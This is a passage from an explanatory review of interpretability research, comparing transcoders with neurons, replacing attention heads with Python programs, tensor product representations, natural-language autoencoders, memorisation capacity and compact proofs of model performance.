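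Fixing the attention patterns also hides why the model attends to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" without explaining why the model attended to that token. The program that copies a list, extracted from a two-layer transformer, does explain that step. It finds the position whose previous token matches the current one. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that their method is a step backwards in this case.

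Cross-layer features can also misrepresent the order of events. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduces them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may leave out real interactions between Copenhagen and Denmark features. Their training method penalizes such shortcuts only lightly, because the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, and a feature that writes equally to four layers has only twice the combined length of one that writes the same amount to just one (√4 = 2).

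Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the local replacement model works like the original by making the same change inside both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In later layers the directions became less similar, and the sizes of the effects differed even more. The graphs are a reasonable source of hypotheses about a few neighbouring steps, but researchers have to test those hypotheses in the original model.

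### A near-perfect match on 150 prompts

A replacement model can match the original much more often. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied language models that store facts about a user between conversations. They report that a replacement for the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. For three larger Qwen models, they report between 97.3% and 98.7%.

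The test was narrow, with only 50 prompts for each of three tasks: extracting a fact, deciding what to do with it, and answering a question from stored facts. A score of 98.7% means 148 matches out of 150. Every prompt ended with the fixed opening of a formatted reply, and the researchers compared only the next token. For the second task, the model had just four options, ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, used varied text and left out the easy tokens. It is also unclear whether the replacement model included the error corrections that Mao and colleagues use when they trace circuits. If it did, near-perfect agreement was almost guaranteed.

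Even taken at face value, the match did not lead to a short explanation. Mao and colleagues removed the ten features that seemed most important for each task and compared the effect with that of removing ten random ones. In the 0.6B model, the effects on the predicted token's probability differed by 26 percentage points when the model was deciding what to do with a fact. For the other two tasks, they differed by about 1 point or less, too little to distinguish from chance.

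### Reconstructing a layer and replacing it

All these transcoders learn to reproduce a layer's output, on the assumption that a better reconstruction makes a better replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured reconstruction error separately from the effect of replacing the layer. Their measure of reconstruction error was the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the squared error of always giving the layer's average output. They measured the effect of replacement by the KL divergence between the final predictions of the altered and the original model.

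A substitute can reconstruct a layer's output closely and still change the model's prediction. Suppose a layer outputs (10, 1), and later layers use only the second number. A substitute that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of only 1, but it changes the prediction. One that outputs (7, 1) leaves the prediction unchanged, even though its squared error is 9.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had measured neurons after the layer's last matrix had mixed them together, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. Neurons also leave no error terms, because they are part of the model.

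Shabalin and Piotrowski counted each neuron as two units because neurons in the models they studied can activate positively or negatively, usually in response to different things. For every token, they kept the strongest activations in each layer, typically between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. Without further changes, this worked badly. On Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average. Ameisen and colleagues had also found that pruned neurons did worse than transcoders.

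Then they added a small correction. If y is the output of the pruned layer, the corrected output is

ŷ = W y + b

where W is a square matrix that starts out leaving y unchanged, and 10,000 steps of training adjust it. The correction adds no new units. Each neuron still writes in a single direction, though W has altered that direction slightly.

With the correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still had a much higher FVU. This was true for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Adding more terms to the correction improved the FVU but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture helps them reproduce the layer's output but doesn't matter to the model's behavior.

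The comparison was not quite even. They trained the correction partly to lower the KL divergence, whereas transcoders normally train on reconstruction alone, and they gave the transcoders no similar correction. Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison shows how much the training goal can matter, so a transcoder with the same fine-tuning might catch up. The result still establishes that reconstruction error is a poor guide to which substitute will best replace a layer.

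### Features that turn out to be neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions each have a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. The table gives the share of neuron features about two thirds of the way through several models, using the 0.6 threshold.

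| Model | Features in the transcoder | Active per token | Neuron features, share of all features | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 45 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 47 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 47 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 41 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 164,000 | 44 | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 53 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

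Most features in these transcoders are not copies of neurons, but the copies are active far more often than the other features. They also matter for the model's performance. For example, Llama 3.1 8B relies on a group of 28 neurons in one layer to add numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the matching features in a transcoder, and removing those features' contributions cut the accuracy of addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

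The remaining features look less like parts of the model. One check compares the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two had a similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same 0.3, while all the other features together gave only 0.05.

If learned features were the model's own units, two training runs should produce the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, slightly more than the 20,480 units they counted in the layer. In these transcoders, many of the features that did not recur had barely moved from their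 random starting directions.

The features a transcoder learns also depend on how they are initialized. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each feature near a neuron's direction, 92% of the features ended up reading a direction fairly similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% otherwise, and training reached the same loss faster. Two transcoders can therefore reconstruct a layer equally well with very different features, so reconstruction quality cannot show which set, if either, the model uses.

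This weakens the case for learned features as the right units, at least in later layers, where the features that best match the layer's computation are mostly ones researchers already had without training anything. Some other features recur between runs without matching any neuron, so the rest of a transcoder may not all be accidental. Transcoders trained with JumpReLU have a substantial number of these recurring features, which Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate. They tested mainly ordinary transcoders, and their work on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary.

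### Where transcoders still do better

Neurons are easy to interpret mainly when they are strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts for each of two units and asked it which unit a new text belonged to. When the texts were the ones that activated each unit most, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse with neurons. Pruning keeps many activations that are strong for a given token but far from a neuron's maximum, so people may understand the pruned model less well than the neurons' most activating texts suggest.

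Transcoders are also better than neurons at isolating narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security". For each phrase, they picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons' activations still indicated whether the phrase was present, but other things activated them even more strongly. Training makes a large difference here too. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder scored 2.6% on a similar test, compared with 21.7% for one trained to work at several widths.

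A transcoder can also combine neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer respond, but they all respond to unrelated things too. Transcoder features that mix two to four neurons pick out "red" cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such features, since a transcoder might learn to recognise a common phrase or a colour even if no part of the model uses it as a unit.

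Neurons are much less useful in early layers, where neuron features are rare and, in some models, almost absent. This may be because early neurons respond to more unrelated things. Tracing a prediction back to the words of the prompt means going through these layers, which may require a transcoder even if neurons are enough in later layers.

The case for using neurons may again be stronger in mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feedforward layer into many small blocks and use only a few for each token. Gemma 4 26B has about 92,000 neurons per layer, and its neurons passed the two-word test 20.1% of the time. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer, so each transcoder for this model would need at least about 369,000 features. They conclude that, in practice, researchers should not use transcoders on mixture-of-experts models, which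 now include most of the leading open models.

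## Can code, equations or plain language replace parts of a language model?

People label a transcoder's features after training, and the replacement model doesn't use the labels. It computes with the features' weights, so it would run exactly the same if someone labelled a feature "French" when it really responds to cooking. A harder test is to put the readable explanation itself into the running model, so that a wrong explanation damages the output. Researchers have tried this with Python programs, an equation and English sentences.

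### Python programs that choose where to look

If xⱼ is the list of numbers at position j, an attention head's output at position i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · M xⱼ

The attention weights in table A determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the matrix M determines what information moves. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) computed A with a Python program that receives only the text, not the model's internal lists of numbers, and left M unchanged.

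They first ran four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and recorded the attention tables of every head. For each head, they wrote a prompt summarising its strongest attention weights and asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 for a Python function that would reproduce the pattern. One prompt describes a head in GPT-2's first layer in which nearly every word attends to itself. Each program got one round of corrections. Programs for all 1,664 heads cost about $150.

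To score a program, they compared its table Â with the real one:

overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first word, 0.2 to the previous word and 0.1 to the current word, and the program predicts 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The smaller values for each word add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 67%.

When the researchers tried every program on every head, the best match was a program Claude had written for a different head for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Choosing from all the programs raised TinyLlama's average overlap by 39 percentage points. So searching through many programs seems to have mattered more than Claude's analysis of each head. Fewer than 1,000 programs were enough for the 1,520 heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B combined,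 with average overlaps of 69%, 74% and 79% respectively. The programs fitted BERT, an older model whose heads can also look at later words, much less well.

Then Hayes and colleagues put the programs into the running models, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, which would turn a perplexity of 10 into 11.6. They measured this on the same kind of stories the programs came from. As a control, they gave heads programs of the wrong type, such as one based on grammar for a head that attends to the first word. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they replaced a tenth of the heads.

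They also ran six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, and found no significant loss until they had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads. Each test had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about 7 points either way, and a modest loss could go unnoticed.

A more serious problem is that some heads hardly matter. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which carries little information, and a program that does the same gets a high overlap. Hayes and colleagues therefore also tested deleting the heads, in the same order as they had replaced them. On the multiple-choice tests, deletion did about as well as the programs until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. So the 30% to 40% figure for GPT-2 is no evidence that the programs reproduce what the heads do. Perplexity is better evidence, because the programs beat deletion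 at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, though in TinyLlama they did so only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

Even when the programs work, they replace only a small part of the model. The weights that compute A for 36 of GPT-2's 144 heads are about 3% of its parameters. The programs don't replace the matrix M or the feedforward layers, so a program can show that a head moves information from a verb's subject to the verb, but not what that information is.

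Some of the programs may also contain a hidden neural network, because Claude could use spaCy, a library for analysing sentences whose standard English parser is a small neural network. A line that means "attend to the subject of this verb" is easy to read, but if spaCy finds the subject, the program has replaced part of one neural network with another.

### One equation for symbols and their positions

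The programs control where information goes, while an equation can replace the information itself, which is the list of numbers that represents a text inside a network. This list has to record word order as well as content. If a network just added together a list of numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be represented by the same list.

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced a solution called the tensor product representation. It pairs each symbol, or "filler", with a position, or "role", and assigns a separate list of numbers to each. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other.

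Take a list of two letters, Q and M. Let Q be (1, 2) and M be (3, 1), and let the role "first" be (1, 0) and "second" be (0, 1). Then:

| Pair | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Q ⊗ first | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| M ⊗ second | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Sum, for the list Q, M | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |

In the sum, the left column is Q and the right column is M. For the list M, Q, the columns are swapped, whereas plain addition gives (4, 3) for both lists.

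Real networks would not store the columns so neatly. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore allow a matrix W and a list b to stretch, rotate and shift the result:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a filler and rᵢ is its role. They tested the equation on ten small recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters, for example turning Q M Z into Z M Q. In each network, an encoder turns the list into a single vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten networks reversed new lists with 100% accuracy.

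The researchers fitted the numbers in the equation so that E came as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. Then they removed the encoder, computed E for lists that neither model had trained on, and gave E to the original decoder. With roles that count from both ends, so that Q in Q M Z is first from the left and third from the right, even the worst of the ten networks reversed 99.98% of the lists correctly. The equation needs one vector for each of the 26 letters and one for each of the 21 positions, and covers about 321 million lists.

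This success depended on the choice of roles. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, which makes sense because a reversed list starts with the last letter. Counting only from the left worked badly, and so did giving every letter the same role. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles but did worse than the successful scheme, which had 21, so having more numbers to fit does not explain the result.

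### The same equation inside a large language model

McCoy and colleagues next tried GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks. They kept the model's own representation of the instructions but replaced its vectors for the problem, at every token and in all 25 layers, with vectors computed from the equation. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer from those vectors.

| Domain | Task | Accuracy of the intact model | Accuracy lost with the equation |
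|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Problems such as 7 + −6 × 3 | Above 96% | 2.36 points |
| Logic | Choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% | Less than in arithmetic |
| Computer code | Predicting what a short Python program returns | Above 96% | Less than in arithmetic |
| Language | Putting a sentence into the passive | 94% | Less than in arithmetic |
| Language | Changing past tense to present | Above 96% | Less than in arithmetic |
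| Language | Turning a statement into a question | Above 96% | Less than in arithmetic |

Researchers could also use the equation to edit the model's vectors. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS should answer −14. If they subtract the term for 3 in its position and add the term for 8, the answer should become −34. This kind of edit worked 97.8% of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Some edits moved a word instead of changing it. After one of these, GPT-OSS treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones.

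In another test, the researchers left certain pairs out when fitting the equation. In the letter experiments, for instance, C never appeared in third place. If a network stored "C in third place" as a separate item, unrelated to C elsewhere, the equation could not predict the vector for that pair. The equation predicted the omitted pairs much better than chance in most cases, but not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic.

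The equation explains less than these scores suggest, because the network still computes the answer. The equation supplies the three numbers and their positions, and GPT-OSS does the arithmetic, including multiplying 3 by −4. McCoy and colleagues also do not explain how a network produces vectors with this structure. They compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow.

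The roles also came from people. In the coding task, the researchers wrote a procedure that identifies a letter as, for example, the second item in the list called x. Identifying these roles is part of understanding the program, and the researchers' procedure did this step. They also fitted a separate equation for each layer and task, 150 in all, to problems built from fixed templates. Extending the method to ordinary text would probably require a way to find roles automatically.

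In one test, the equation's vectors worked better than the language model's own, which looks like a success but is a failure of fidelity. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model computes at the full stop. For complex sentences, the decoder got 71% exactly right using vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% using vectors from the equation. They infer that the model stores the symbols imperfectly and the equation removes the noise. That may be so, but the decoder must then give different outputs for the two sets of vectors on at least a quarter of the sentences.

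### One sentence for each feature

English is easier to read than Python or tensor products. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to rewrite one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, in English. They replaced the layer's feedforward part with a transcoder that has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active for any token. A language model described each feature in one sentence, based on texts that activate it.

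Next they removed the transcoder's encoder, the half that determines which features are active, and replaced it with another language model, Llama 3 8B. They gave Llama the text so far and one feature's description at a time, and asked it how strongly that feature should respond on a scale from 0 to 10. The transcoder's decoder then turned these predictions into the layer's output.

The transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a Pythia model trained on a quarter of the data. With all the descriptions in place, the loss matched that of a model trained on 10% to 15% of the data, about as bad as setting the layer's output to zero. Predicting that every feature was inactive, without using the descriptions, would have worked almost as well.

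Most of the trouble comes from false alarms. Specificity is the share of inactive features that the predictor correctly calls inactive. Each token has 32,768 − 32 = 32,736 inactive features, so even at 99% specificity the predictor would wrongly switch on about 327 of them. Even if it also found all 32 active features, 91% of the features it switched on would be wrong.

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Features really active |
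|---|---|---|
| 80% (about what Paulo and Belrose observed) | 6,547 | 32 |
| 99% | 327 | 32 |
| 99.9% | 33 | 32 |
| 99.99% | 3 | 32 |

Paulo and Belrose reduced the false alarms by rescaling the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. This also switched off many features that the predictor had identified correctly. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

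A description such as "words about cooking" may fit every text that activates a feature and still be useless for replacing the feature, if most words about cooking don't activate it. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing descriptions from pairs of very similar features, so that the description has to include how they differ.

Using a larger predictor helped only slightly. In a companion experiment on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the research group EleutherAI used an autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 50 of them active. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 42% of the active features from their descriptions, and the 70-billion-parameter version 44%. Even when the researchers asked only about active features, the predicted strengths correlated with the real ones at just 0.1 to 0.2.

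### Descriptions that a network can turn back into numbers

A more recent method drops the fixed list of features and trains a network to write the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a vector h of activations from one layer and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the error

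‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the texts preserved enough information to recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. This is a large advance on one-sentence labels, but the figure measures reconstruction, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that reconstruction poorly predicts what happens when a substitute is put into the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions affect behaviour. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. They also replaced the original activations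 outright with those built from the edited description. This didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used a layer already known to hold the planned rhyme.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can be enough to reconstruct an activation accurately without describing it truthfully. The reconstructor needs only a text that distinguishes one activation from others, whatever the text means to a person, just as a shelf mark is enough to find a library book without describing its plot.

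Several experiments support them. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though Chalnev cautions that this does not show the descriptions are good. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying test on Qwen2.5-7B. Verbalizers normally start by learning from another model's plausible guesses about what the network is representing. When researchers trained one on implausible statements first instead, it reconstructed activations nearly as well, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even with the normal start, only 7.6% of statements were plausible by the end of training.

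Some evidence does support the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the input text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. They also used the descriptions to form hypotheses that they could test in other ways. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data with translated questions but untranslated answers.

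Later work has made the descriptions more accurate, but better reconstruction still doesn't guarantee a better explanation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, added information from earlier tokens, and ended training with a short phase that rewarded true claims about the text. False claims became less common, and the new version did better on most of their tests. But with longer training, the descriptions became less likely to mention how the model solved a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing also point out that a verbalizer could satisfy the training goal by repeating the input word for word, which would recover the activations without explaining them.

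### Describing what a whole stack of layers does

An activation is a state, so even a true description of it leaves out how the model computed it. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao tried to describe the change in activations instead. Hao's natural language transcoder takes the difference between a model's activations before the first layer and after the last, writes two or three short points about it, and reconstructs the difference from those points.

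In a first experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, the reconstructions captured 50.3% of the variance. They led to the same most likely next token as the original model 29.5% of the time, with a KL divergence of 2.22. Hao then checked 100 of the texts to see whether they predicted a plausible continuation and whether they were right about which tokens the layers had made more or less likely.

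| | Right about the tokens | Wrong about the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible continuation | 20 | 28 |
| Implausible continuation | 28 | 24 |

Only 20 passed both checks. Plausible texts were right about the tokens 42% of the time, and implausible ones 54% of the time. The gap may be due to chance because there were so few texts, but the results give no evidence that plausible descriptions are more likely to be correct.

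Hao's verbalizer, unlike an ordinary transcoder, takes the difference itself as input, so all 24 layers must run before it can produce any text. It therefore summarises the layers' result and cannot yet replace them.

### Does the explanation need a network to read it?

All of these experiments used neural networks somewhere, but at different stages.

| Experiment | What it replaced | What stayed neural | Does the explanation need another network each time it runs? |
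|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Where some attention heads look | What the heads copy, and all other layers | No, except where a program calls a neural parser |
| McCoy and colleagues | The vectors that represent a problem | The computation of the answer | No |
| Paulo and Belrose | The encoder of one transcoder | The transcoder's decoder and all other layers | Yes, Llama 3 8B |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | An activation at one point, in a few tests | The rest of the model | Yes, a verbalizer and a reconstructor |

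Using Claude to write the Python programs doesn't undermine them as explanations. Nobody fully understands Claude, but anyone can read a finished program, run it and compare its output with the attention head's. The equation also runs by itself, and a person can read its roles and sum, but they have to accept fitted vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers that they can't interpret.

Unlike code or an equation, an English sentence computes nothing, so the function that replaced the encoder in Pythia was the sentence together with Llama 3 8B, a model 50 times the size of Pythia. The replacement test requires every function in the surrogate to be explainable, and this combination is not. Better descriptions might lower the loss, but the function would still not be explainable unless people could predict the activations from the sentences themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge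 the same difficulty with their verbalizer, which they call a black box that might infer things the activation does not contain.

The bank would have this problem if one of its forty rules were something like "refuse applicants whose finances look unstable" and a language model decided what counts as unstable. An applicant could read every rule and still be unable to check the refusal.

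## How small can a replacement for a large model be?

The replacement test limits the surrogate to a size s, and how small s can be depends on how far the model's abilities can be compressed. Forty rules may be enough to predict who repays a loan, because the prediction depends on only thirty facts about each applicant, but a language model has to continue text on any subject.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

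Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games by their estimate, counting only sensible ones, and nobody knows a compact way to judge how good a position is. People who tried to distil the game into instructional books have largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of Go have a long tail, so that however many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones would still improve the player's game a great deal.

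The number of possible games proves little by itself. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and large piles also allow astronomically many games. Yet a player can play perfectly by following one short rule, which is to leave piles whose sizes, written in binary and combined with XOR, give zero. The case for Go therefore rests mainly on people's failure to find such a rule, and they may not have looked in the right place.

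Object recognition is a stronger case against small replacements, because its complexity comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones in it. None of this follows from a general principle, and people can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed networks were not understandable.

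A 2023 forum post, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, applies the same reasoning to language models. It argues that any other kind of model, trained on all human text until it predicted as well as GPT-4, would obviously be no simpler. One interpretability researcher objected that neural networks add difficulties, such as superposition. Both may be right, because a good rewrite could untangle overlapping features but would still have to include the facts about balloons.

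### Two gigabytes of facts

Some facts have a minimum size. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year an institution was founded. If we know only that it was between 1500 and 2025, recording the year takes about 9 bits, and no program can compute it from something else.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many such bits a network can store. They invented people, chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists, and trained language models on the resulting biographies. The length of the lists determines how much information each person adds:

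log₂(67,200 dates × 200 cities × 300 universities × 100 subjects × 263 employers × 2 pronouns) ≈ 47.6 bits

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reuses the test and gives the same total. Models of many sizes and designs could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. That is enough to store the details of about 336 million of the invented people, not counting their names. Someone reading 350 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 300 years to read those details as six-sentence biographies.

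Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Suppose each token is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so it carries 10 bits. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of 1/4, only 2 bits of uncertainty are left, so the model must have stored the other 8. Measured this way, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83. In a later experiment with random labels, reported in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), capacity was about 0.78 bits per parameter.

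| Source | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1 GB |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | About 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.78 | 0.8 GB |

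The last column shows what a model could hold under favourable conditions, and real models probably hold less. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk into the training data for every useful one, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise details until they reach capacity, then begin to replace those details with general patterns.

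Facts do not seem to be getting easier to compress. Bojie Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones did not recall detectably more facts than older ones of the same size. By contrast, earlier research that Li cites found that general ability per parameter doubled about every 3.5 months. Future surrogates might therefore need far fewer parameters for skills but just as many for facts. In mixture-of-experts models, factual knowledge also depended more on the total number of parameters than on the number active for each token. Counting only the active parts of a surrogate, as researchers often do with transcoders, would therefore miss much of the model's knowledge.

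None of these experiments measured the length of an explanation. The link between stored bits and explanation length is inferred from a counting argument. A surrogate with n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ sets of facts, so if it has to answer every factual question as the network does, it needs at least as many bits as the network has stored. This also applies to a surrogate that looks its answers up in an encyclopedia, because the encyclopedia is part of the surrogate.

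The inference gets weaker if the test allows errors or covers fewer inputs. With an ε of a few percentage points, a surrogate could leave out the most obscure facts. A surrogate that only had to reproduce the network's grammar could leave out nearly all facts.

### Is a long table hard to understand?

A table of 300 million birthdays is long, but anyone can understand it. Bushnaq made a similar point in a September 2023 debate, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. His opponent, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, argued that strong chess players memorise how to play certain endgames, and this knowledge may have no short description. Bushnaq agreed that networks probably contain such parts, for instance one that stores the name of Tom Cruise's mother, but he compared them to a hard disk. Once researchers know that a part only stores data, they can set it aside and study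 how the rest of the network selects which entry to use.

The replacement test could allow for this by setting a generous size limit for tables and a strict one for the code that uses them. The tables would need entries that people can read, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Otherwise someone could label all the weights as data and pass the test without explaining anything.

People can miss problems in a table even when they can read every entry. Sarkar (2022, *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*) calculates that one person would need over 40 years to check the labels of ImageNet's 14 million images, at 30 seconds each. For years the collection included photographs of real people labelled with slurs, and thousands of researchers trained models on it. Anyone could have understood those labels, but people overlooked them until researchers examined the collection itself.

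Bushnaq expects the part of the network that isn't stored data to have a short description. Networks often do well on new inputs even when they have more weights than training examples, and learning theory implies that a function that does this must be simple in some sense. A polynomial with 175 billion terms, as many as GPT-3 has parameters, would fit its training examples but fail on new ones.

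This argument doesn't apply directly to large language models, which usually have fewer weights than training tokens. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Bushnaq also argues that the weights overstate a network's complexity, because many different settings of them compute the same function. But a description simpler than the weights can still be far too long to read. If GPT-3 shrank a thousandfold, 175 million numbers would be left.

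### Short programs that explain little

A short program can still explain little, like the one that scrambles passwords. A program that plays perfect Go by trying every possible continuation would also fit on a page, but in practice it would never finish choosing its first move, and reading it wouldn't teach anyone to play well.

A trained network can also have a short description that doesn't help a person understand it. AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. In principle, its training code and random starting numbers determine all its weights, so together they are a complete and fairly short description of the trained network. By Rao's measure, the length of the shortest program, such a network is simple. But running that program takes an enormous amount of computation, and a person would have to follow all of it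 to learn why the network prefers one move to another.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure how much calculation it takes to prove that a network performs well, instead of the length of the code. Running the network on every input gives a perfect proof without any understanding of the network, but it takes the most calculation. People who understand how the network works should be able to prove its performance with less calculation.

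The test used 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feedforward layer. Each transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Their average accuracy on the 16.8 million possible inputs is 99.92%. The attention head gives a number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, then copies what it attends to.

One shortcut uses a mathematical property of these transformers. The network must be correct on the input 10, 40, 25, 7 if it is correct on every simpler input that keeps the largest number, 40, and the last number, 7, and uses at most one other number from the original. These simpler inputs include 40, 10, 10, 7 and 40, 25, 25, 7. There are far fewer simple inputs than possible inputs, so the proof is much shorter. An even shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

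| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of worst cases | About 2 million | 34.9% |

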